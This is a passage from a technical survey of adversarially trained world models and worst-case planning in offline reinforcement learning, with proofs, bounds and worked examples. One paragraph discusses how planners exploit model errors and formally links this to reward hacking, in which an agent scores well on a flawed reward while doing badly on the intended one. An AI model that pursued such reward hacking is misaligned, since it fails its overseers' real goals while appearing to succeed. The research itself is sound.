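# Adversarially trained world models as approximations to worst-case planning

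## Why planners exploit learned models, and what planning for the worst case means

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose sequences of actions that collect as much reward as possible, a world model is a learned function that predicts the environment's next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. The agent can use the model to test behaviour without acting in the environment, which helps when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. But a model fitted to limited data is wrong in some places, and a procedure that picks the behaviour with the highest predicted value tends to choose behaviour whose value the model overestimates.

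Worst-case planning is one response to this exploitation. It replaces the single fitted model with a set of models that all fit the data reasonably well, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them. Finding that model exactly is usually too hard, so practical methods train an adversary, a learned component that searches for bad models or disturbances. The protection this gives depends on how close the adversary comes to the true worst case.

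### States, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a walking robot, perhaps the angles and speeds of its joints). The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

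The discounted return of a run is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a policy, $V_P^\pi$, is its expected return when the environment behaves according to $P$, and a value function gives this expectation for each starting state. The subscript matters because the same policy can have a high value under one model and a low value under another.

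### Fitting a model and using it

A world model is trained on a dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action and what followed. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimize the average of $-\log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ over the dataset. The result is called the nominal model. In *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), each neural network outputs a bell curve over the next state and reward, and the fit improves when the curve is centered on the recorded outcomes and is no wider than it needs to be. When the observations are images, researchers often convert each image into a shorter vector and have the model predict the next vector, as in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025).

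An agent can use the fitted model to train a policy. Commonly, it starts from a recorded state, runs the current policy inside the model for a few steps, adds the imagined transitions to a pool of synthetic data, updates the policy on a mixture of real and synthetic transitions, and repeats the process. Alternatively, a planner can search for a sequence of actions when it needs one, without using a policy. Agrawal and colleagues' planners look for the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to a goal. A planner can search by sampling (drawing many sequences, keeping those with the lowest predicted cost, and drawing new ones near them) or by following the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the actions. In practice, the agent often executes only the first few actions and then plans again from the state it has reached.

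### Model exploitation

Policy training and planning both select behaviour by its predicted value, so they tend to favour behaviour whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a thousand candidate plans all have the same true value, and the model's errors about them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The model will then overestimate the value of the plan it ranks highest by about 3.2 standard deviations, even though it is right on average. With a million candidates, the figure is about 4.9. Real errors are not independent in this way, but selection still favours overestimates.

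*CriticJEPA* (2026) expresses the same point, for planners that minimise a cost, as an identity in which the predicted cost of a plan equals its true cost minus the model's optimism about it. A search can lower the predicted cost by improving the plan or by raising the optimism, and the objective does not distinguish the two. In a test on 720 planning problems, a gradient-based planner cut the true error of its plans from 25.3 to 23.0 in its first 10 steps. After 90 steps the true error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the optimism had nearly doubled. Planners that sample can behave in the same way. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found released world models on which longer search lowered the predicted cost but made the plans worse.

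Rigter and colleagues use a simple example in their paper's appendix to show how a policy can exploit a learned model. States and actions are single numbers, and actions lie between −1 and 1. The reward equals the state, and the next state depends only on the action. The dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. Rigter and colleagues fitted a model to this data by maximum likelihood. The model matched the data inside that range, but it predicted that an action near 1, well outside the range, would lead to the largest next state. They then trained a policy in the model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After 15 iterations, the policy chose an action near 1, with a value estimate they describe as significantly too high.

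No recorded transition lies within 0.7 of that action, so the prediction there depends on how the network happened to extrapolate. A different network might have extrapolated downwards, in which case the policy would have avoided the action and at worst missed an opportunity. An overestimate is worse because it leads the policy to choose the action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, this kind of mistake tends to correct itself because the agent tries the action, sees a disappointing result and refits the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn from a fixed dataset with no further interaction, so it cannot correct the model this way. The main concern is then coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. *RENEW* (2026) notes that robotics, driving and healthcare are typical settings for offline learning,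 since they have large records of past behaviour. Those records reflect what earlier drivers or doctors chose to do, and a new policy may choose actions that they don't cover.

Researchers have described policies as "exploiting" model errors since at least the 1990s, mostly using the term loosely for any choice of actions that relies on the model overstating their value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it more narrowly. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that $V_P^{\pi} > V_P^{\pi'}$ but $V_{P'}^{\pi'} > V_{P'}^{\pi}$. For finite state and action spaces, the paper proves that this must happen whenever the set of policies allows small variations in every direction, unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. The reversal may be tiny, however.

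A second theorem in the same paper gives the longest effective horizon at which no pair of policies can suffer a reversal greater than a chosen tolerance on both sides. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the horizon depends on $\delta$, the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions at any state and action. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1.) With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is 11 steps, which is short for a model whose predicted probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point. The maximum also includes states and actions that are absent from the dataset. In the one-dimensional example, the data don't keep $\delta$ below 1, and at $\delta = 1$ the guarantee covers little more than a single step.

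Planners do not always exploit learned models, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. It suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step may together explain this. The check covers only one task and three training runs, so it is weak evidence of how often planners avoid the problem.

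### The maximin problem

If one fitted model is untrustworthy away from the data, a natural step is to stop relying on one. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, his doctoral thesis, describes the robust approach as one that works with a set of plausible models and needs no probabilities over them. This is the uncertainty set. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest expected return it obtains under any model in the set, and the aim is to find the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, state the problem for offline data as follows:

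$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_D} V_P^\pi, \qquad \mathcal{M}_D = \left\{ P \in \mathcal{M} : \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[ \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)^2 \right] \le \xi \right\}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies considered and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models, for example everything that a neural network of a certain shape can represent. $\hat P_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ is the nominal model, TV is the total variation distance, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the state-action pairs in the dataset $D$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{M}_D$ therefore contains every model whose predictions on those pairs stay close to the nominal model's, and the number $\xi$ sets how close. The minimisation over $P$ is called the inner problem, and the maximisation over $\pi$ is called the outer problem. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ is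 the maximin policy. Uehara and Sun take the reward as known, while Rigter and colleagues let the model predict it, so their minimum also ranges over rewards.

The average covers only the dataset, which explains most of the method's behaviour. In the one-dimensional example, every model in the set must roughly reproduce the recorded outcomes for actions between −0.3 and 0.3. The constraint doesn't restrict predictions for an action near 1, so some model in the set sends that action to a very low state, provided $\mathcal{M}$ is flexible enough. The worst-case value of choosing 1 is therefore poor, while the worst-case value of choosing 0.3 stays near the value in the data. The maximin policy picks something close to 0.3 without anyone having to label the region beyond 0.3 as uncertain.

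If the true environment belongs to $\mathcal{M}_D$, the worst-case value is a lower bound on real performance, because the minimum over the set cannot exceed the value under the true environment. Uehara and Sun choose $\xi$ so that the set contains the true environment with high probability. A smaller $\xi$ makes the set more likely to exclude it, while a larger one admits less plausible models and makes the policy more conservative.

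The standard objection is that the method is too cautious. Rigter concedes that a robust policy may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve one very unlikely case. In the example above, an action of 1 might be excellent, but the maximin policy would never try it. In one respect, though, the method is less cautious than its name suggests, because it takes the minimum over models, but within each model $V_P^\pi$ is still an average over chance outcomes. A policy that ends in disaster once in a thousand runs under every model can still score highest if its other runs go well enough.

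The worry for AI safety is that exploitation grows with the strength of the search, because a more capable optimiser examines more options and so finds more of its model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally links exploitation to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function while doing badly on the intended one. It shows how to turn any case of exploitation, in its narrow sense, into a case of reward hacking, though not the other way round. Some safety proposals therefore build the minimum over models into the agent's objective, so their effectiveness depends on how well that minimum is found. One example is Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism about Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which Rigter and colleagues list among methods that optimise worst-case performance.

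### Replacing the minimum with a trained adversary

Computing a policy's worst-case value directly would mean evaluating the policy in every model in the set and keeping the lowest value. With neural networks, every setting of the weights that satisfies the constraint is a separate model, so there are infinitely many to evaluate, and the evaluation would have to be repeated each time the policy changed. Rigter and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the worst model in the set.

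Gradient descent makes it possible to work with one model instead of comparing many. The method adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the current policy's predicted return, while a second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the data. It then updates the policy to do better in the altered model, and alternates between the two updates. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The method also doesn't need to estimate how uncertain the model is at each point. Rival approaches use these estimates to penalise unfamiliar actions, but the estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. On the one-dimensional example, 15 iterations of Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, RAMBO, left the model accurate between −0.3 and 0.3 and made it predict low states elsewhere. The policy settled near 0.3, about where an exact solution should put it.

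"Adversarial training" has two meanings in this literature. In RAMBO, it means training a model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data. Agrawal and colleagues use it to mean training a model to predict well on inputs altered by small perturbations chosen to maximise its prediction error.

A model of a robot with dozens of state variables cannot be plotted and inspected as a one-dimensional model can. Gradient steps lead to a model that is worse for the policy than its neighbours, but that model may not be the worst in the set. The inner optimisation error is the amount by which the value the adversary reaches exceeds the true worst-case value. If a policy's true value is 60 and its worst-case value is 50, but the adversary gets no lower than 75, the supposedly pessimistic estimate is 15 points above the true value and is no longer a lower bound. The outer problem can make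 this worse because it selects policies by their value under the adversary's model. It therefore favours policies against which the adversary does badly, which is a form of model exploitation that relies on the adversary's failures instead of the model's errors.

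## Theory: what an exact solution would guarantee, and why it is hard to compute

A computer can solve the maximin problem exactly, without a trained adversary, if the environment has a modest number of states and the uncertainty set has a convenient shape. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), independently showed how. The uncertainty sets that offline reinforcement learning produces do not have that shape, which is a large part of why practical methods only approximate the solution.

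### Robust dynamic programming

Ordinary dynamic programming rests on a rule for updating values. The value of a state is the highest figure, over the available actions, for the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that might follow. Starting from any guess, a program applies this rule (the Bellman update) to every state, over and over, until the values stop changing. The robust version replaces the average under the nominal model with the lowest average that the uncertainty set allows:

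$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may choose from after action $a$ in state $s$.

Consider a single update, ignoring the immediate reward and the discount for simplicity. A risky action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its nominal value is 9. A safe action always leads to a state worth 8, so an ordinary planner chooses the risky one. Now suppose the true distribution for the risky action may lie anywhere within a total variation distance of 0.2 from the nominal one. The adversary does the most harm by moving 0.2 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the value of the risky action falls to 7, and the safe action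 becomes the better choice. Any radius above 0.1 would change the decision.

With more than two possible next states, the adversary moves probability from the most valuable states to the least valuable, so finding the minimum requires little more than sorting the states by value. Each sweep through the states multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary method. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. Robust planning in a small problem therefore takes only somewhat more computation than ordinary planning.

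### Rectangular sets

The robust update solves a separate small minimisation at each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not limit its choice at any other. The set of models is then the product of the individual sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. It is called rectangular because two quantities that vary independently within their own intervals fill a rectangle.

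Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the adversary never has to trade off one part of the environment against another. Lowering one state's value can only lower the values of the states that lead to it, so the model that is worst at every state-action pair separately is also worst overall. There is also an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, regardless of the history.

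However, a rectangular set can include combinations that make no physical sense. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 100 for completing two manoeuvres, and the only unknown is whether the floor has low or high friction. On low friction, the first manoeuvre succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. On high friction, these probabilities are swapped. The floor is the same throughout, so the chance of completing both is 0.45 either way, and the worst-case value is 45. But a rectangular set that contains both models must also contain one with high friction during the first manoeuvre and low friction during the second. In that model the chance of completing both is only 0.25, so the worst-case value drops to 25.

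Sets that keep such links are less pessimistic but much harder to work with. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that for general sets, even the inner problem of computing the worst-case value of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Wiesemann and colleagues also identified a tractable middle case, in which the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another but its choices in different states must be independent. In this case, the best policy may have to randomise.

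### The guarantee for offline data

Robust dynamic programming starts from a given uncertainty set, whereas Uehara and Sun build theirs from a dataset. Their set contains the models whose average squared distance from the nominal model is at most $\xi$. For a class of $|\mathcal{M}|$ models and a dataset of $n$ transitions, they make $\xi$ proportional to $\ln(c|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure and $c$ is a constant. The set therefore shrinks with more data and grows with a larger model class.

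Because worst-case values are lower bounds whenever the set contains the true environment, a performance guarantee follows quickly. Take any comparison policy $\pi^*$, and suppose it is truly worth 80 but has a worst-case value of 70. The maximin policy has the highest worst-case value of all, so its own is at least 70. Its true value is no lower than that, which means it gives up at most 10 relative to $\pi^*$. The loss depends only on how pessimistic the method is about $\pi^*$, however badly it underrates every other policy. (The argument needs the exact minimum, not just the lowest value that an adversary happens to reach.)

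It remains to limit the pessimism about $\pi^*$. For any model $P$ in the set, the difference between the policy's value under the true environment $P^\star$ and its value under $P$ is at most $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ times the average total variation error at the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits. The effective horizon enters twice because the policy can meet an error at every step, and each error can cost it the rewards of all the steps that follow. But the dataset limits errors where the data lie, and $\pi^*$ may go elsewhere. Uehara and Sun bridge the two with a coverage coefficient:

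$$C_{\pi^*} = \sup_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi^*}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P^\star(\cdot\mid s,a))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P^\star(\cdot\mid s,a))^2\big]}$$

The numerator averages over what $\pi^*$ visits in the true environment, and the denominator averages over $\rho$, the distribution that produced the data. The coefficient is the largest factor by which any model in the class can be worse for $\pi^*$ than it is on the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximin policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

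$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*} - V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{c'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\,\ln(c\,|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c'$ is another constant. Quadrupling the data halves the bound.

If $\pi^*$ is the policy that collected the data, the coefficient is 1. If it spends 20% of its time in situations that make up 1% of the data, the coefficient can reach 20. The coefficient is infinite when $\pi^*$ goes somewhere the data never reach and some model in the class is wrong only there. In the one-dimensional example, the theorem can therefore guarantee a result nearly as good as always choosing 0.3, but it gives no guarantee relative to choosing 1. This is still a considerable advance, because earlier theory for general classes of models required the data to cover every policy. The new bound holds for all covered policies at once, including those that depend on the whole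 history.

The data can cover $\pi^*$ without containing the exact states it visits. When the next state is a linear function of known features of the state and action, plus noise, the data suffice if they include the directions in feature space that $\pi^*$ uses. Uehara and Sun also treat environments whose state consists of many variables, each influenced by only a few others. A version of the method adapted to that structure needs data covering each small group of variables, but not every combination of all the variables.

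The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to establish in practice. First, the true environment must belong to the class of models. For instance, a network that outputs a single bell curve cannot represent an environment in which a ball bounces either left or right, because the true distribution has two peaks. Second, the data must cover a comparison policy that is worth matching. The coverage coefficient depends on the true environment, so nobody can compute it from the dataset alone.

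### What an average limit permits

A limit on the average error still allows large errors on individual pairs. If $\xi = 0.01$, the adversary can reach the limit by agreeing with the nominal model on 99% of the recorded pairs and, on the other 1%, predicting outcomes that have no overlap with those the nominal model predicts. That 1% may well be the records that matter most, such as the few in which a vehicle came close to a collision.

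Away from the data, only the choice of model class restricts the adversary. It can use its small allowance on the data to send the agent to an unrecorded state, then give that state any dynamics the model class permits.

The effect can be severe even with perfect coverage. Suppose the policy that collected the data earns a reward of 1 at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, for a value of 100. If the adversary picks records that the policy has a 1% chance of meeting at each step, and makes them lead to an unrecorded state with no reward and no way out, the policy's value drops to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50.

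The adversary does more damage by spreading the same allowance evenly. Because the constraint averages squared distances, an error of 0.1 on every record also gives an average of 0.01. The adversary can then send the agent to the dead end with probability 0.1 at each step, and the value falls to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.9)$, or about 9. Keeping the worst-case value above 90 against this adversary would require $\xi$ to be below about 1.3 in a million.

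### How large the bound is

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar guarantee to support their algorithm, ROMBRL, which trains a world model against the policy. Their uncertainty set limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal model to at most $\epsilon$. This divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the nominal model, of the logarithm of how much more probable the nominal model makes them than the alternative does. It is zero when the two agree, and it has no upper limit. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that the set contains the true environment with high probability, and bounds the gap to a comparison policy by

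$$\frac{\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\,4\epsilon + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} + \frac{L}{n}\right)}\,, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2|\Phi|}{\delta}$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the number of models in the uncertainty set and $c$ is a constant whose value they don't give.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have a value above 100. The leading factor, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, is 10,000, and it multiplies the square root of the coverage coefficient times the statistical term (everything under the second root). To guarantee a gap of at most 10, a tenth of the possible range, the product under the square root must be at most one in a million. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, the leading factor is smaller, but at 100 steps it is still about 4,000, so the product must be at most about six in a million.

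Chen and colleagues' fusion-control experiment used 111,305 transitions. Suppose coverage is perfect, $\epsilon = 0$, $c = 1$, and $L = 10$ (about 550 candidate models and a 5% chance of failure). At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound for a dataset of that size is about 980, nearly ten times the largest possible value. Reducing the bound to 10 would take about ten trillion transitions.

Uehara and Sun's bound shrinks faster, needing about ten million transitions with the same generous settings. The difference comes from the step in each proof that compares a model's average error on the dataset with its average over the distribution behind the data. Chen and colleagues allow the squared error to vary as much as any quantity between 0 and 1 could, and obtain $1/\sqrt{n}$ at this step. Uehara and Sun obtain $1/n$ by using the fact that an error that is small on average cannot vary much.

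Both calculations make the theory look more practical than it is, because a class of 550 models is tiny. A network with 100,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, can represent up to $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ different models, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2.2 million. For a class that large, even Uehara and Sun's bound would require about two trillion transitions. This count is crude, since many settings of the weights give nearly identical predictions, but a better count would have to shrink the logarithm by several orders of magnitude to make the bound informative.

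A better proof would not remove all of the difficulty, though. If the class of models is flexible enough, Uehara and Sun's set contains the dead-end adversary that spreads its allowance evenly, so a limit near one in a million is necessary there. A Kullback–Leibler limit is stricter against that adversary. Moving a small probability $t$ to an outcome that the nominal model rules out increases the divergence by about $t$, but the squared total variation by only $t^2$, so an $\epsilon$ of about 0.001 would be enough to keep the worst-case value above 90.

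Chen and colleagues also derive how large $\epsilon$ must be for the set to contain the true environment. For models that output independent Gaussian distributions, as most neural world models in this field do, the required $\epsilon$ grows with the ratio of distinct state-action pairs to transitions in the data. The result holds in the limit where every recorded pair recurs many times. Datasets with continuous states rarely contain the same pair twice, so the ratio stays near 1 and the theorem's condition fails. In practice, researchers tune $\epsilon$ in these settings.

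### The dispute over two lemmas

Uehara and Sun give a second version of their method, CPPO-LR, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' formulation. It keeps every model whose average log-likelihood on the data comes within a set margin of the best. Average log-likelihood is easier to calculate than a total variation distance. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues state that the analysis of CPPO-LR is incorrect and name Lemmas 6 and 7 in Uehara and Sun's appendix, but they do not explain there what is wrong with the lemmas.

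The true environment belongs to the set because of Lemma 7, which states that, with high probability, no model in the class fits the data much better than the true one. For a finite class, the proof is short. If the data come from the true environment, the ratio of any other model's likelihood to the true model's likelihood averages at most 1. The probability that this ratio exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$, and summing over the models shows that the probability of any ratio exceeding this threshold is at most $\delta$. Uehara and Sun's lemma extends the claim to infinite classes by covering them with a finite number of brackets. Their printed proof gives a failure probability of $e\delta$ instead of the stated $\delta$, but correcting this slip changes only a constant. Conversely, Lemma 6 states that a model that fits the data nearly as well as the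 true one must also be close to it in total variation. It adapts a 2020 result by Agarwal and colleagues, part of which Chen and colleagues use in their own proof. Chen and colleagues may have a more serious flaw in mind, but they give no reason for the charge, so it is hard to assess.

If the lemmas do fail, the guarantees for CPPO-LR lose their support, including the extension to infinite classes of models. The proof of the total variation guarantee above uses neither lemma, relying instead on a separate result about maximum likelihood estimation and a standard inequality for sample averages. RAMBO's theoretical motivation also appears to be safe, because Rigter and colleagues cite a guarantee for the total variation set, which they call Theorem 5 of Uehara and Sun's paper. The theorem number and some of the terms differ from those in the version that Chen and colleagues criticise, so this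 conclusion is based on the two results concerning the same set, not on a line-by-line comparison.

### Why the offline problem resists exact solution

Under Uehara and Sun's limit on average squared error, the more error the adversary introduces at one state-action pair, the less it can introduce at others. Suppose the data consist of two equally common pairs and the limit is $\xi = 0.01$. The squared errors at the two pairs can then sum to at most 0.02, so the permitted combinations of errors fill a quarter of a disc, rather than the rectangle that separate limits would give. The robust Bellman update cannot track how much error the adversary has already introduced at other pairs.

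Uehara and Sun describe the maximin step as computationally inefficient. They also suggest that it fits the framework of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose algorithms are practical for small numbers of states. But those algorithms assume a rectangular set, so they would need some modification to solve this problem exactly. Wiesemann and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns general sets, and a particular non-rectangular set may still have structure that an algorithm can use.

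One option is to enlarge the set until it becomes rectangular. In the example with two pairs, the adversary could then have an error of up to 0.14 at both pairs at once, whereas the original budget allowed that at only one. The result is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set contains the true environment, but it becomes useless as the data spread over more pairs. With a hundred equally common pairs, the adversary could use the whole original budget to be completely wrong at any one pair, so the enlarged set would let it be completely wrong at all of them at once.

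Uehara and Sun's alternative algorithm, PS-PO, drops the explicit minimum. It starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. It then repeatedly draws a model at random from the updated distribution and improves the policy slightly inside that model. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the policy has little chance to exploit any one model's mistakes. However, the guarantee holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, so a policy may do badly in a particular environment. The method also needs samples from the updated distribution, which are hard to obtain for a large neural network. Rigter and colleagues instead kept the worst-case objective but did not compute the minimum exactly.

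## Theory: what remains of the guarantee when the adversary falls short

An exact worst-case value is a lower bound on real performance as long as the uncertainty set contains the true environment. But a trained adversary reaches only one model in the set, and the policy's value in that model may be well above the minimum. Write $W(\pi)$ for the worst-case value of a policy, $U(\pi)$ for the value that the adversary reaches, and $P^\star$ for the true environment. Then

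$$W(\pi) \le V_{P^\star}^{\pi} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W(\pi) \le U(\pi)$$

These inequalities don't determine whether $U(\pi)$ is above or below the true value, because $U(\pi)$ is an upper bound on a lower bound. On its own, it guarantees nothing about real performance. A longer search can find a lower $U(\pi)$, which proves that the earlier figure was above the worst-case value, but it cannot prove that the new figure isn't also too high.

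### What a limit on the inner error guarantees

Part of the guarantee survives if the adversary is never far off. Suppose the inner optimisation error, $U(\pi) - W(\pi)$, lies between 0 and $e$ for every policy. The outer search picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $U$, while an exact method would have picked the maximin policy $\pi^\dagger$. Then

$$W(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; U(\hat\pi) - e \;\ge\; U(\pi^\dagger) - e \;\ge\; W(\pi^\dagger) - e$$

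The first step uses the limit on the error, the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest $U$, and the third holds because $U$ is never below $W$. The chosen policy's worst-case value is therefore at most $e$ below the best achievable. Subtracting $e$ from the reported value also restores a valid lower bound on real performance. In the previous section, a comparison policy with a worst-case value of 70 guaranteed the maximin policy a real performance of at least 70. With $e = 5$, the guarantee falls to 65. If the outer search also stops at a policy whose $U$ is $d$ below the highest available, the guarantee falls by a further $d$.

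The proof needs the error at only two policies. With a perfect outer search, the loss is at most the error at $\hat\pi$ minus the error at $\pi^\dagger$. An adversary that was wrong by the same amount everywhere would lead to the right policy and merely report too high a value for it. The damage comes from uneven errors. Consider three policies:

| Policy | True worst-case value | Value the adversary finds | Inner optimisation error |
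|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −10 | 7 | 17 |

The outer search picks C, the policy on which the adversary failed most, and C's worst-case value is 15 lower than A's. The average error here is 6, but a small average would not prevent this. If we added 997 policies with worst-case values below 5, and the adversary evaluated them all exactly, the average error would drop to 0.018 and the search would still pick C. Someone who checked the adversary on 100 of these policies drawn at random would miss C nine times in ten.

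C may still do well in the real environment, since its true value could be anything from −10 upwards. The method no longer gives a reason to expect this. A sensible check is to attack the chosen policy again from many starting points. If one of these attacks finds a value of −4, the reported 7 was at least 11 too high. But if training then resumes with C's value corrected, the outer search may select another policy that the adversary evaluates inaccurately.

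### Where the error comes from

Sometimes the adversary cannot represent the worst model. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, note that adjusting every transition probability separately is difficult when there are many states, so their adversary for such problems multiplies the nominal probabilities by weights that depend on chosen features of the next state. The resulting family of models has the same form as the exact solution for certain limits on Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the features can express the value function. If they can't, the worst model may lie outside the family, and further training will not reach it. Reweighting also leaves zero probabilities at zero, so if the nominal model ruled out the dead end described in the previous section, this adversary could never send the agent there.

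An adversary can also be weak by design. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that applies random disturbances and gradually make it more selective. It chooses each disturbance with probability proportional to $\exp(-v/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the agent's resulting value and $\alpha$ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose one disturbance leaves the agent with a value of 0 and another leaves it with 10. At a very high temperature, the adversary picks each about half the time, so the average value is about 5. At $\alpha = 5$ the average is about 1.2, and it approaches 0 only as $\alpha$ does. The weak start makes training easier, but the inner error remains if training ends before the temperature nears zero.

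Even with a rich enough family, gradient descent can stop at a local optimum. Suppose that descent from the nominal model reaches a local minimum where the policy's value is 40, while another permitted model would reduce it to 10. The gradient at the local minimum is zero, so the adversary stops there with an inner error of 30. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in problems with finitely many states if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular and the adversary adjusts the transition probabilities directly. Their proof does not cover an adversary that adjusts the weights of a neural network.

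The adversary also depends on an estimate of what the policy is worth. Many methods run the model for only a few steps and use a learned value function $\hat V$ for everything that follows:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{h-1} + \gamma^h\, \hat V(s_h)$$

With $h = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 in $\hat V$ at the final state changes the estimate by 9.5. An adversary trained on this estimate steers towards states that $\hat V$ rates poorly. Training doesn't reward it for reaching a state from which disaster follows two steps later unless $\hat V$ already reflects the disaster. Chen and colleagues point out that imagined transitions stored earlier in training become outdated as the model changes, so the value function may also lag behind the model. Errors in $\hat V$ can make the reported value too low or too high.

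A relaxed constraint can also make the reported value too low. Many methods add a penalty to the adversary's loss instead of enforcing a hard limit $\epsilon$ on the model's divergence from the nominal model. Chen and colleagues describe RAMBO as minimising the policy's return plus $\lambda$ times the divergence in excess of $\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance. This makes $\lambda\epsilon$ a constant, so $\epsilon$ has no effect on which model the adversary chooses.

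A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that moving the model a distance $t$ from the nominal one lowers a policy's value by $ct$, where $c$ measures how sensitive the policy is to the change. Let the divergence be $t^2$ and the limit be 1. A hard limit would let the adversary move to $t = 1$ and lower the value by $c$. With a fixed penalty, it stops at $t = c/(2\lambda)$ and lowers the value by $c^2/(2\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 10$, the results are:

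| Sensitivity $c$ | Fall in value under the hard limit | Fall in value under the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 |

The penalty is right for only one level of sensitivity. The adversary changes the model too little when it faces the least sensitive policy. Against the most sensitive one, the model moves to $t = 2$, outside the uncertainty set, so the inner error becomes negative. Suppose the most sensitive policy is worth 100 under the nominal model and 60 in the worst case, while the least sensitive one is worth 40 and 30. The penalised adversary's estimates of their worst-case values are 20 and 35. The outer search therefore picks the least sensitive policy, which has the lower worst-case value, even though its estimate is only 5 too high. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, ROMBRL, adjusts the penalty's multiplier during training to avoid this.

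### The order of play

In worst-case planning, the policy comes first and the adversary responds to it. Reversing the order gives the agent an advantage, or at least no disadvantage, because it can then tailor its policy to a known model:

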